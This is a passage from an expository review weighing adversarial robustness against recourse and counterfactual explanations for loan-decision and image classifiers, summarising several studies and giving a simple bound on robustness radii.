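| MNIST | −6% | +35% | 100%, 100% |

The new networks were also much more accurate under attacks that changed each feature by up to 0.1. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

The distances to counterfactuals leave out people for whom the search found none. On the credit card data, the distance rose even though a quarter of the searches failed. *Counterfactual Training* attributes the increases to the loss of nearby but implausible counterfactuals, and argues that longer searches would succeed more often. The large drop in distance on Give Me Some Credit is harder to explain. The method was supposed to make the network rely less on age, but its measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71.

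### The cost of recourse

In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) measured how ordinary adversarial training affects recourse. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, with eight values of ε from 0 to 0.3. They searched for counterfactuals with several methods, including Wachter's algorithm, C-CHVAE and random sampling in growing spheres.

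Recourse always required larger changes to the input under the robust models than under the ordinary ones, and the difference grew with ε. The success rate fell and on average reached zero for ε above 0.2. On the Adult dataset, deeper or wider networks gave similar results. The searches had limited resources, so they may have missed counterfactuals.

The paper's theorems add little to this because they bound the difference in costs without showing which model has the higher cost. For linear models, they also start from a formula with an extra factor of λ compared with the one in Pawelczyk and colleagues' work. Their bound therefore shrinks to zero as λ does, while the actual costs approach |score|/‖w‖ for each model and generally stay different.

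The measured increase reflects a real conflict between preventing manipulation and allowing recourse. Suppose a bank can prove that its refusal of an applicant stands for every change to the application smaller than ε. Then the applicant cannot get the loan through either a false statement or a genuine improvement smaller than ε, because the classifier's only input is the form, which looks the same in both cases. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, likewise point out that robustness at ε rules out all recourse that requires a change smaller than ε.

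There is also a limit to how robust a model can be for everyone. Suppose a decision depends only on income, and the bank refuses someone who earns £39,000 but lends to someone who earns £45,000. A threshold of £40,000 gives them radii of £1,000 and £5,000, and a threshold of £42,000 gives each £3,000. The two radii cannot add up to more than £6,000, because the boundary has to lie between the two incomes. More generally, if x and y have different labels and the distance is a norm, r(x) + r(y) is at most d(x, y).

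If ε is more than half the distance between two people with different labels, a classifier can be robust at ε for both only if it gives them the same label. When many such pairs exist, adversarial training may push the classifier towards refusing nearly everyone. This could be one reason the success rates fell to zero in Krishna and colleagues' experiments.

### A different radius for each person

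Hardy and colleagues propose letting the training radius vary, and they tested two existing methods that do this. One enlarges an example's radius when an attack on the example fails and shrinks the radius when the attack succeeds. The other, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, pushes the decision boundary away from correctly classified examples, up to a set limit.

They compared both adaptive methods with ordinary training and with four fixed values of ε on Adult, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit. For each network, they generated recourse for 1,000 people with unfavourable predictions. Recourse required smaller changes under both adaptive methods than under fixed-radius training, and under MMA the changes were almost the same size as under ordinary training. Networks trained with MMA resisted attacks better than ordinary networks, but less well than fixed-radius networks did within the radius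 they were trained for. In a test with one search method, the counterfactuals were also closer to real examples of the favourable class than those from fixed-radius training.

Hardy and colleagues find it surprising that MMA adds robustness while barely increasing the distance to counterfactuals. The distance to a person's nearest counterfactual is their robustness radius if both use the same norm and permitted set, so making a refusal harder to game by small changes also makes it harder to overturn. But the paper measures robustness over all test inputs and counterfactual distance only over people with unfavourable predictions. In Give Me Some Credit, 93% of people have the favourable label, so much of the added robustness may protect approvals. The attacks also use l∞, while the counterfactual distances use l2. Average robustness can therefore rise with little increase in average counterfactual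 distance.

### Robustness in one direction or for some features

A bank could make only its approvals robust. Approved applicants with a small error on their form would then keep their loan, and refused applicants would not have to change more to get one. According to *Counterfactual Training*, Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2024) go further by adapting adversarial training to make a model susceptible to changes towards the favourable label, so that people have recourse with high probability. Users can specify which features must stay fixed.

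This protects applicants, but it doesn't stop them from lying on their applications, because a false application can turn a refusal into an approval just as genuine recourse does. A bank worried about fraud needs its refusals to be robust, but robust refusals also mean that applicants must make larger changes to get approved.

A more promising option is to require robustness only for features that people can manipulate without becoming more likely to repay. In the earlier notation, the bank makes r(x; P) large for a permitted set P that contains only changes to those features. The fourth bank can do this by ignoring how long applicants spend on the form. The defaulter then can't get a loan by changing the time they spend on the form, but will get one with another £2,000 in savings.

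The nearest counterfactual is now ten times as far away, but the applicant has lost only the advice to spend 12 more seconds on the form, and following it would have led to a loan they were unlikely to repay. Hardy and colleagues argue that recourse should bring people genuinely closer to the favourable class, because otherwise both lender and borrower take on financial risk. The recourse costs that Krishna and colleagues measured do not separate genuine improvements from changes that only flip the classifier's decision, so part of the increase may harm no one.

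This solution fails for features that are both relevant and easy to misstate, such as self-reported income. The bank then has to check payslips, because the form alone isn't enough to verify the figure, whatever training method is used.

### Does a better model turn attacks into explanations?

The difference between attacks and explanations depends on the set of permitted changes as well as the model. The image experiments offer some support for the argument that only the model's quality matters, since similar searches produce noise on an ordinary network and antlers on a robust one. But ACE finds understandable changes for ordinary classifiers too. An understandable change can still flip the label wrongly, as the cheekbones example shows. Robustness is also not the same as quality, since the robust digit classifiers missed real changes of digit.

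Augustin and colleagues based their case on l2 robustness, and their results may not hold for other norms. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) points out that a line drawing added to an image can be a small change, measured by the number of pixels altered, yet still mean something to people.

The effect of training is also hard to separate from the effects of the data and the generator. The same kind of training made counterfactuals beyond the boundary more plausible for digits and less plausible for housing. When a diffusion model generates the images, some of their meaning may come from that model rather than the classifier. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* reduces this problem by applying one generation method to all seven classifiers, but only one of them was robust, and it may have differed from the others in other ways too.
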